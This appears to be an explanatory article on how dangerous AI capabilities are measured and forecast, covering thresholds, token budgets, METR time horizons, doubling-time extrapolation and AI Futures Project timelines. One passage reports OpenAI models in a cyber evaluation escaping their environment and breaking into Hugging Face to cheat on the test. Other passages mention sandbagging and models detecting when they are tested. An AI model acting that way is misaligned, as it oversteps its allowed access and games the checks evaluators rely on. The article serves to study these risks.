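# Measuring trends in dangerous AI capabilities: units, instruments and testable forecasts

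## What does it mean to measure a dangerous capability?

A dangerous capability is an ability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system that could contribute to severe harm. Public debate centres on cyberattack, help with biological weapons, and the automation of AI research itself. Companies that build the most advanced general-purpose systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test their models for these abilities, as do public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). People who read the results still disagree, often sharply, about how dangerous the systems are and how soon they will become more dangerous. Some of that disagreement is about the systems themselves, but much of it is about measurement: which tasks the testers chose, how long they let a system work, what unit they reported, and whether the reader is looking at the latest score or the trend in earlier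 scores.

### Skills, harms and thresholds

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, counts a skill as dangerous if it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". By this definition, the danger depends on who is using the model and what they lack, so an impressive skill may be harmless. A model that writes working attack code may give a criminal group the one thing it was missing, whereas someone who learns about uranium enrichment from a model still lacks centrifuges and fissile material.

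Developers turn this idea into thresholds, which are capabilities at which they have said they will act. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds each for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before release. It reaches "Critical" if it introduces a new kind of route with no ready precedent, and safeguards must then also be in place during development. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives someone with only a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if, among other things, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

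Such if-then commitments are attractive because they don't require anybody to agree on a forecast. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, pointed out in a call for research proposals in early 2025 that people who expect fast progress and people who expect slow progress can sign the same promise, because it binds only if a system reaches the specified capability. Governments have picked up the approach. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

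The resulting thresholds differ. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, report that the thresholds in the two American state laws start at more than 50 people or more than one billion dollars. They also point out that Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on how much additional harm is expected, whereas OpenAI's thresholds depend on what the model can do, so a model can cross OpenAI's High threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic dropped its cyber category in February 2026. The thresholds also change over time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework.

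The wording of a threshold also doesn't specify how to test for it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concedes that the company cannot yet give much advance detail on which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Someone has to choose the tasks, run them, and defend the claim that a result amounts to "significant help" or "dramatic acceleration".

### Where a score comes from

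An evaluator gives a system tasks, lets it work under a protocol, and scores the output by a rule. The protocol sets the conditions: which tools the system has, how many attempts it gets, whether its safeguards are on, and how large its token budget is. A token is a fragment of text, often part of a word, and the budget caps how many tokens the system may read and write during a task. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) explains that the resulting rate depends not only on the model but also on the scoring rule, the sampling, the threat being considered and the method used to elicit the behaviour. An evaluator can therefore change the rate without changing the model.

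An invented example shows how much a score can depend on the test's rules, even when the system stays the same. An evaluator tests a system on twenty hacking exercises. A skilled person would need at most an hour for each of the ten short exercises and most of a working day for each of the ten long ones. The evaluator allows one million tokens per exercise. The system solves nine short exercises and one long one but runs out of tokens on the rest, so the evaluator reports 50%. A colleague allows twenty million tokens per exercise, and the system solves the same nine short exercises and seven long ones, which makes 80%. Both scores are correct. If the colleague counts only the first answer the system submits for each exercise, and four of its sixteen successes came on a later try, the score falls to 60%.

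Real effects can be larger than that. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the most capable systems in AISI's *More compute, more capability* handled cyber tasks that take a skilled human roughly two hours. With 50 million tokens, they handled tasks that take about 14 hours. But the effect varies by task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared the budgets that published evaluations typically use with much bigger ones. The bigger budget added about 12 percentage points on average on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, with wide differences between models. It added about 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) and HealthBench (medical conversations). AISI thinks extra tokens help most where a system can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an exploit.

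The scoring rule also affected results. Letting a model submit repeatedly raised scores by 6 to 17 points on all five benchmarks where McFadyen and colleagues examined this. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, resubmitting added 25 points when the model was told after each attempt whether its answer was right, and only 9 when it was not. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then moved away from it, so a run's score depends on whether the rule counts the best answer or the last one.

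Elicitation is the effort testers make to get the best performance a system can give, through better prompts, further training, tools and more attempts. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a statement about a capability that leaves out the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". For dangerous capabilities, the natural standard is the effort a real attacker would make, and developers do not always show that they have met it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults one company for listing elicitation techniques without linking them to what a plausible attacker would do. Attackers also range from well-funded states to teenagers, which is a reason to report results at several levels of effort and not only at the highest.

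### Why a pass and a fail carry different weight

If a system breaks into a test network without help, it can do so under those conditions, even if it fails on later attempts. But the success must be genuine. CSIS recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into another company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. A score based on stolen answers is not evidence of the skill being tested, though the theft is evidence of a different and alarming skill. Luck can also produce a success, so McFadyen and colleagues treat a task as within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two of five runs.

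A failure has many more possible explanations than a success. The system may lack the ability, but it may also have run out of tokens, lacked a tool, misread a clumsy prompt, refused, or deliberately done badly (known as sandbagging). The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. No model AISI tested completed it on a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at ten million would have recorded only failures, some of them caused by the budget rather than a lack of ability. The problem may be getting worse. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

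Repeated failures are stronger evidence that a system lacks a capability when the test protocol gives a capable system a better chance of success. Suppose that a capable system would succeed on each attempt with probability $q$ under the chosen protocol, that a system without the capability would never succeed, and that attempts are independent. A capable system then fails $n$ times in a row with probability $(1-q)^n$. With a weak protocol, where $q$ is 5%, the probability of ten straight failures is about 60%, so they are very weak evidence that the capability is absent. A strong protocol that raises $q$ to 50% reduces that probability to less than one in a thousand, which makes ten failures good evidence of absence.

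The conclusion therefore depends on $q$, which we cannot learn from the failures alone. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends a positive control, which means running the same procedure on a reference model already known to have the capability. This is sound advice, but it does not work for a capability that no system has yet displayed, because no model is known to have it.

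If a system fails at easy steps that the dangerous task requires, even under a generous protocol, there is a decent case that the risk is low. That case has become harder to make for frontier models. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that early results for a forthcoming model, Astra, were strong enough that it "cannot rule out" the Critical cyber level, which is a statement about the limits of the tests so far. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported further evaluations and designated Astra as the company's first model at that level, which is a claim about the model.

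### Units and instruments

An instrument consists of the tasks, scoring rules and statistical model that turn behaviour into a number. A unit is what the number counts, such as degrees on a thermometer. AISI's cyber tasks and the software tasks of METR, an American evaluation organisation, are both used to measure an AI system's time horizon in hours. The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. The two sets of tasks belong to different instruments even though they share a unit, and a four-hour cyberattack task is not necessarily as hard for an AI system as a four-hour programming task.

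Other instruments give other units. The simplest is the percentage of tasks solved. A capability index combines many tests into points on a single scale. Uplift trials measure the difference or ratio between the results of people who work with AI and those who work without it. Anterola and colleagues would express cyber thresholds in dollars of expected harm per year.

Most of these numbers mean little without a human baseline, the measured or estimated performance of people on the same tasks. A score of 60% is impressive if experts score 40%, but not if they score 95%. The right comparison group depends on the threat. In many cases, Open Philanthropy asks for baselines from both professionals and novices, with adequate tools, time and incentives, because an instrument calibrated only on experts doesn't directly measure how much a beginner gains.

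Tests also have ceilings. Once systems solve nearly every task, a test can no longer distinguish a good system from a better one. The longest task in AISI's suite of narrow cyber exercises would take a person 12 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on almost all of the longest tasks, so AISI could say that they were very capable but could not determine the upper limit of their abilities.

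### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what the user means it to measure. A reliable measurement is not necessarily valid. For example, a multiple-choice virology exam might give the same score on every run and still be poor evidence of whether anyone could grow a virus in a laboratory.

Psychologists worked out this problem long ago because they had to measure traits such as personality, which can't be observed directly, with noisy questionnaires. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) takes the term "construct validity" from a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl and proposes applying psychology's formal models to AI tests. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences, found that researchers often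 define the key concepts behind their benchmarks poorly.

A test of a dangerous capability can overstate or understate what a system could do in the real world. AISI notes that the networks on which it tested Mythos Preview lack security features that real ones have, which makes them easier targets. Repeating the test would not correct this error. A test that confines a system to a small budget errs in the other direction, by understating what the system can do. Evaluators also use "reliability" to mean how consistently a system succeeds at a task. This is a property of the system rather than the test, so a perfectly reliable test can show that a system is unreliable.

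### Levels, trends and doublings

A level is how capable a system is at one date, as measured by one instrument. A trend is how the level of the best systems changes across release dates. Every weakness in the levels therefore also affects the trend. A trend can also mislead because a change in the measurement protocol partway through can look like a change in AI capabilities.

Many of the trends in this field are claims of exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The usual summary is the doubling time. If a quantity starts at $H_0$ and doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months it stands at $H_0 \times 2^{t/d}$. Here is an invented case that starts at one hour and doubles every four months:

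| Months elapsed | Doublings | Length of task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 hour |
| 4 | 1 | 2 hours |
| 12 | 3 | 8 hours |
| 24 | 6 | 64 hours |

On an ordinary chart scaled to fit the last row, the first two rows would lie almost on the floor. A logarithmic axis gives every doubling the same height, so in effect it plots the middle column, and steady exponential growth becomes a straight line. Faster growth makes the line steeper, and a change of pace shows up as a bend. (Percentages do not lend themselves to this treatment for long, since nothing doubles past 100%.)

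This convenience also makes large errors easy to miss. From the same starting point, a doubling time of seven months instead of four leads to about 11 hours after two years instead of 64, although the two lines are only half an hour apart after the first four months. And because the axis squeezes large numbers together, an error of one doubling looks equally small anywhere on the chart, even though it is the difference between one hour and two at the bottom and between 64 hours and 128 at the top.

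## How does extrapolating a trend differ from judging what AI can do now?

Two people can accept every point on a chart like this and still disagree about whether to worry. One extends the trend line until it reaches a dangerous level. The other looks at what the newest system can do now and finds it some way short of that level. Their arguments have different premises, so they can go wrong in different ways.

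The trend argument runs as follows:

1. On some measure, the level of the best systems has been doubling at a steady rate, and it will keep doubling at that rate for as long as the forecast needs.
2. The unit keeps its meaning as values rise, so that a 100-hour task is the same sort of thing as a one-hour task, only longer.
3. Systems become dangerous at a threshold that the forecaster can state in this unit.
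4. Therefore, systems will become dangerous at about the date when the line reaches the threshold.

The level argument, when someone uses it to reassure, goes like this:

1. The test covers the feared capability, or a step that the capability requires.
2. The testers' elicitation came close to what a determined attacker would manage.
3. The system failed.
4. Therefore, the system lacks the capability.

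A level argument meant to alarm needs only a genuine pass on a test that covers the capability.

An argument about the current level of AI capability supports conclusions only about current systems. Someone who says that no current system could run a major cyberattack alone may be right, but next year's systems might be able to. To argue that this won't happen soon, they need a growth rate, which makes theirs a trend argument too. Extrapolating a trend also requires a measurement of current capability, and any errors in that measurement carry over into the forecast.

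### The time to a threshold

If the present level is $H_0$, the threshold is $H^*$ and the doubling time is $d$, the wait is

$$T = d \times \log_2\left(\frac{H^*}{H_0}\right)$$

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the current time horizon and the threshold. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that the best system has a time horizon of 4 hours and the threshold is a working month, or 167 hours. The ratio is about 42, which is 5.4 doublings. If the test overstated the horizon tenfold, the true horizon is 0.4 hours, which adds 3.3 doublings.

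| Present level | Wait if $d$ is 4 months | Wait if $d$ is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 21.5 months | 38 months |
| 0.4 hours | 35 months | 61 months |

If a test overstates AI's current level tenfold, correcting the error postpones the forecast date by only 13 months at the faster rate, or 23 at the slower one, however far away the threshold is. The effect of an error in the slope grows with the distance to the threshold. Mistaking a seven-month doubling time for a four-month one makes the forecast 16 months too early in this example, and would make it 27 months too early if the threshold were a working year of 2,000 hours. So the objection that the test overstates what AI can do weakens a trend argument less than it seems to, unless the overstatement is enormous or the danger is close.

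The postponement stays fixed only if the overstatement does. If the test horizon doubles every four months while the ratio of test horizon to real horizon doubles every twelve, then after a year the test horizon has grown eightfold and the real one only fourfold. The real doubling time is therefore six months, and the test overstates the rate of progress as well as the current level. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam calculates that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the tasks AI completes in OpenAI's own work, at the same 80% success rate. He concedes that exponential growth can close a gap like that, since even a hundredfold difference is only seven doublings. But he also claims that the gap is widening, which would be more damaging to an extrapolated trend.

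The doubling time has also varied, although the formula treats it as constant. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time on METR's tasks at around 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. In the invented example, these rates give waits of 24, 33 and 37 months, so the forecast depends heavily on which period the forecaster averages over.

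The unit also has to remain usable until the forecast can be checked. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and human researchers checked. Two years is about as long as the most optimistic wait in the table, so anyone checking such a forecast will probably have to change instruments partway and then show that an hour on the new one means the same as an hour on the old one.

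### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

In May 2026 METR published a new edition of its time horizon chart, which put Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at about 16 hours. Many people on social media reacted with alarm. The forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that Mythos had "broken" the chart, because it solved so much of METR's task set that nobody could now measure the limits of AI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus urged calm in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*.

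Marcus objected that the 16 hours refer to a 50% success rate, which is a low standard for work that has to be reliable. He is right about reliability, but METR also publishes a chart for 80% success, which Marcus grants has the same general shape at a much lower level. Naam reads 4 hours for Mythos from that chart. Going from 4 hours to 16 takes two doublings, so requiring 80% success delays the forecast by eight months if the doubling time is four months. At 95% or 99%, as Marcus says, there is no curve to extrapolate, and the delay could be much longer.

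Whether a 50% success rate is a low bar also depends on the job. It is too low for a company that sends AI output straight to customers, but it may be enough for an attacker who can easily try again. If attempts were independent, an attacker would succeed at least once in five tries 97% of the time. The true figure is lower because a system that fails a task often fails it again for the same reason, but a 50% success rate at cyberattacks is still hard to call reassuring.

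His other main objection, that the chart covers only software tasks, concerns the unit of measurement. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* had already argued this at length about the trend METR published in 2025. METR scored its own tasks for "messiness" on a 16-point scale. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The tasks had unambiguous instructions and automatic scoring, and the system did not have to deal with other people. On other kinds of work, AI could be improving more slowly as well as starting from a lower level, in which case the slope of the trend would differ too.

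How much this matters varies with the danger. Software tasks resemble the daily work of an attacker or an AI engineer, but success at them is weak evidence of an ability to grow a virus. Marcus adds that much of the recent gain probably came from tools such as code interpreters and not from the underlying model. That matters for predicting whether larger models will continue the trend, but it doesn't reduce what the system can do now, since attackers can use tools too.

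Marcus also warns against extrapolation with his "trillion pound baby", an infant who doubles in weight in four months but will not keep doubling until college. Very few exponentials go on for long, and he lists things that might stop this one, including shortages of energy and chips. We know how much adults weigh, but nobody knows the equivalent limit for an AI system, and the worrying forecasts need only five or six more doublings. The objection shows that growth must slow at some point, but gives no reason to think it will slow before the threshold.

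The alarmed side's argument also had a problem, because 16 hours was so close to the test's ceiling that it was only a lower limit. That is consistent with a system exactly on the old trend or far above it. Wildeford's observation was therefore a good reason to worry about the instrument, but not evidence that progress had sped up. Marcus pointed out that Mythos was not far off trend on a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

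If Mythos was a one-off jump, every later forecast date comes earlier by the same amount, but if it began a steeper trend, the whole remaining wait shrinks. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI), the newsletter writer Zvi thought the one-off reading was tenable if one looked only at public models, but not after METR's data on Anthropic's unreleased models appeared in November.

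Later evidence supported both camps. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found some capabilities still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit fairly well with Marcus's suspicion that the gains would concentrate where a machine can check the answer.

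### How the AI Futures Project gets a date

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, became known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. Its forecasts are the most explicit arguments from trends in the field.

The group's original method starts from METR's time horizon and its doubling time. The forecasters choose the horizon at which a system would count as an Automated Coder, meaning that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. They convert that horizon into the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) that such a system would need. A simulation then estimates when a company will reach that level, allowing for AI speeding up the work in the meantime.

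Small changes in these inputs move the date a long way. AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the date earlier. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and he cut the 80% horizon he required of an Automated Coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On a plain exponential, the shorter doubling time reduces the entire wait by more than a quarter, and the lower threshold reduces it by another six months. His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that of his co-author, Eli Lifland, moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

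The second of those cuts shows that the method is weakest at the threshold, which nobody has measured, whereas METR has roughly measured the doubling time. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that they do not know which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree strongly about how far the trend will curve upwards.

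So in August they added other yardsticks, of which they like coding uplift best. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference to an engineer's speed, so they assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 today, 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. The formula is the same as before:

$$T = 5 \times \log_2\left(\frac{20-1}{2-1}\right) \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

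That gives May 2028. The threshold is easier to defend than a horizon of one year or three, but the present level is now the uncertain input. An internal Anthropic survey gave an average uplift of 4, whereas a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2 (METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part). The formula gives September 2027 with an uplift of 4 and May 2029 with 1.2.

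Kokotajlo got similar dates from horizons, uplift and revenue, which the group found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is limited evidence, since all three are inputs to the same simulation. Group members' overall medians for the arrival of an Automated Coder still ranged from November 2027 (Kokotajlo) to January 2030 (Lifland), and Lifland's 90th percentile was in 2070.

Less than three months later, the forecast changed sharply. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of that by November below 4%.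 They all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, absent a deliberate slowdown. This milestone is more demanding than the Automated Coder. It requires AI researchers good enough that a company would rather rely on them alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Zvi quotes Lifland as saying that his median for it had been about 2030.

They supported the new date with several calculations:

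| What they extrapolated | Date of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Research taste (skill at choosing what to try), in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of labour uplift, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Growth in software uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| The existing model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

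The earliest date is also the least trustworthy. It comes from keeping the few simulated futures that fit a result to which the model had given a very low probability. A miss like that means the model may well be wrong. The group acknowledges this and lists possible explanations, but could not settle on one. The research taste row is not a separate check on this date, because its extrapolation is a simplified version of the same model, and the group used the simulation to judge which settings for it were plausible. The other three rows are simpler extrapolations, with dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, but they are not independent evidence either, because they draw largely on what AI companies and their staff report about themselves.

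All of this also depends on METR's estimate. At the bottom of METR's range, the same 80% share would mean that AI speeds up progress by only about 1.2 times. Outsiders cannot judge where in that range the true figure lies, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even Ajeya Cotra of METR, who is among the most alarmed, wants "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence". Zvi, who had expected fast progress all along, puts a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people now treat a possibility as the baseline. That seems about right. The November evidence is a good reason to forecast an earlier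 date, but it cannot support one as precise as February.

### Why detected danger lags behind actual danger

Arguments about what AI can do now have their own built-in bias toward underestimating danger. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) describes this bias with a simple mathematical model. The model places danger on a single scale, with tests for different points along it. A system fails every test above its true level, and tests below that level detect what it can do only some of the time. Evaluators report the highest level that any test revealed, so their report can be too low but never too high.

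How far it falls short depends on the sensitivity of the tests, $k$. If $k$ is the same all along the scale, the average shortfall settles at $1/k$. The chance that the tests have still not noticed the crossing of a threshold $y^*$ is

$$P(\text{missed}) = e^{-k(y-y^*)}$$

which shrinks as the system moves further past the threshold. In other words, the alarm tends to go off late.

In the paper's illustration, danger runs from 0 to 10, rises by one unit per time step, and becomes unacceptable at 5. With sensitive tests, evaluators notice the crossing half a step late on average. With tests a quarter as sensitive, they notice it 1.5 steps late on average, and there is a just under 10% chance that they never notice. A second version has less testing above level 6, as might happen if nobody had the money to build harder tests. The chance of never noticing the crossing is then about 10% even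 with the sensitive tests, and 40% with the weaker ones. If the danger threshold lies in the range with less testing, the chance of missing it exceeds 80%. Moving all the testing to the top of the scale doesn't solve the problem, because evaluators then have little idea how close systems are to the threshold until they have crossed it.

The numbers are only illustrative, and the model leaves out false alarms, such as a pass obtained by cheating, but the mechanism is plausible. When tests are equally good at every capability level, the shortfall is constant, so the measured line runs below the true one but has the same slope. When evaluators run out of tests hard enough for the highest levels, the shortfall grows, and the measured line flattens while real capabilities keep climbing. On a chart, this would look just like the slowdown that sceptics expect.

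### When a smooth trend looks like a sudden jump

A scoring rule can also make gradual improvement look abrupt. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) described abilities that were absent in smaller models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. If dangerous abilities appear that way, a trend gives no warning of them, and a low score last month is no reassurance.

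Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the sudden jumps came from tests that gave credit only for a perfect answer. Suppose a task has ten steps that must all go right, and each succeeds independently with probability $p$. The whole task then succeeds with probability $p^{10}$. As $p$ rises from 50% to 80%, the score goes from 0.1% to 11%, and when $p$ reaches 95%, the score is 60%. The skill improves steadily, but a chart of completed tasks shows almost no progress and then a leap. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic problems to give partial credit for nearly correct answers, the scores rose gradually instead.

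The way tasks are scored explains many of the early examples of sudden emergence, but probably not all of them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by how well they predict text. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until text prediction reached a certain level and then rose, even when scoring gave partial credit. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell and colleagues, 2024) found that training a model specifically on a task makes the jump appear in weaker models, which can give some advance notice.

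For dangerous capabilities, the word "mirage" is slightly misleading. A cyberattack that fails at the ninth of ten steps may do no harm, so all-or-nothing scoring can be the right measure of damage even when it is a poor measure of progress. The jump from 11% to 60% would be a real increase in harm. An evaluator who recorded only completed attacks would have had little warning of it, but one who also recorded the success rate at each step would have seen it coming.

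## How does human working time serve as a unit of AI capability?

Most forecasts that extrapolate a trend in dangerous capabilities use hours of human work as their unit. METR introduced this unit, called the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is attractive because somebody can always write a longer task, and because most readers know roughly how much work a person can do in an afternoon.

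Human time is a proxy for a task's difficulty, so a 16-hour horizon does not mean that the system works alone for 16 hours. AI systems are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

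### From timed tasks to a trend line

METR gets from tasks to a doubling time in six steps:

1. Its staff collect self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a program that scores the answer. The tasks take people anything from a second to about 30 hours.
2. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks, generally from the same instructions that the AI systems get. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an estimate.
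3. The AI system attempts each task six times, within limits on time and tokens. Reviewers then look for runs in which it cheated.
4. METR fits a logistic curve to the system's successes and failures. The curve is S-shaped and falls from near 100% for the shortest tasks towards zero for the longest.
5. The length of task at which the curve crosses 50% is the system's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.
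6. METR plots the horizons of the systems that led the field at their release against their release dates, on a logarithmic axis, and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

The geometric mean in step 2 is the $n$th root of the product of the $n$ times, so one very slow person affects it less than they would affect an ordinary average. Release dates enter only at step 6, so the earlier steps do not force the horizons to grow exponentially. METR also tried a straight line and a hyperbola (which reaches infinity at a finite date), and both fitted the horizons of models from 2019 to early 2025 worse than an exponential did.

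The curve in step 4 is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

where $P$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the task's human time, $h$ is the system's 50% horizon and $\beta$ is the steepness of the curve. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and $P$ is one half. Each time the task gets twice as long, the logarithm of the odds of success falls by $\beta$.

Take Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model for which METR published horizons in December 2025: 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. The first figure is 10.7 times the second, or 3.4 doublings. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so

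$$\beta = \frac{\ln 4}{\log_2(289/27)} \approx \frac{1.39}{3.42} \approx 0.4$$

With $h$ and $\beta$ in hand, anyone can work out the length of task for any other success rate:

| Success rate | Task length on the curve |
|---|---|
| 20% | 52 hours |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 95% | about 2 minutes |
| 99% | about 7 seconds |

Read literally, the table describes a programmer who has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes most of a working day, but who fails 5% of two-minute tasks.

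### Why METR publishes no 99% horizon

The figures at the bottom of that table are unreliable because the method cannot measure very high success rates. One of the original paper's main authors explained why in a note that METR published in January 2026.

One reason is that the curve has only two adjustable numbers, $h$ and $\beta$, so it cannot bend separately at the top and the bottom. If a new model does better on very long tasks, the best-fitting curve becomes flatter, and the model's 80% horizon can fall even though it is no worse at anything. The task set is also far too small. Catching a failure that happens once in a hundred tries would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of lengths, and METR had 228 in total. Finally, the method would need almost every task to be free of faults. If 2% of them were broken, a perfect system would score 98%, and the method would put every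 model's 99% horizon at zero.

The two-number curve already gives questionable results at 80%. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original data, had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of four. The ratio was nearly 11 for Opus 4.5, then four again for Claude Mythos Preview, with horizons of about 16 hours and 4 hours. The ratio probably varied because the data are too thin to estimate a separate $\beta$ reliably for each model, not because Anthropic's models became much less dependable during 2025 and recovered the following spring. METR researchers found that a single $\beta$ shared by all systems predicts results on unseen tasks better, and Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) confirmed this on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy in *On the estimation and validity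 of AI time horizons*.

The choice of curve matters much more at very high or very low success rates than near 50%. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared METR's curve with an exponential decay on a large collection of mathematical programming puzzles. The two curves ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. But an exponential decay with Opus 4.5's 50% horizon would put its 95% horizon at 21 minutes, compared with two minutes on METR's curve. METR has not measured the trend at very high success rates but expects it to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which is a reasonable guess.

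A 50% time horizon could mean that a system solves half of all tasks of that length every time, or that it solves each of them half the time. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all 26 systems they studied. A system's repeated runs at a task all ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

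An attacker who keeps trying therefore gains less than they would if the attempts were independent. If the attempts followed GPT-5's pattern, six of them would solve only about two-thirds of the tasks, though that is still plenty for someone who can choose among many targets.

### How new versions moved the numbers

METR has changed its instrument several times, and each change moved the horizons, the doubling time or both.

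| Version | Tasks | Effect on horizons | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time Horizon 1.0, March 2025 | 170, of which 14 take 8 hours or more | (starting point) | 196 days since 2019, 165 since 2023, 109 since 2024 |
| Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 | 228, of which 31 take 8 hours or more | GPT-4 down 35% or 57%, depending on version; GPT-5 up 55%; Opus 4.5 up 11% | 196 days since 2019, 131 since 2023, 89 since 2024 |
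| Modelling fix, March 2026 | Same | Recent models down by up to 20% | Slightly longer |
| TH2, November 2026 | Many longer and more open-ended tasks added | Best models at about a working week | About 3.6 months |

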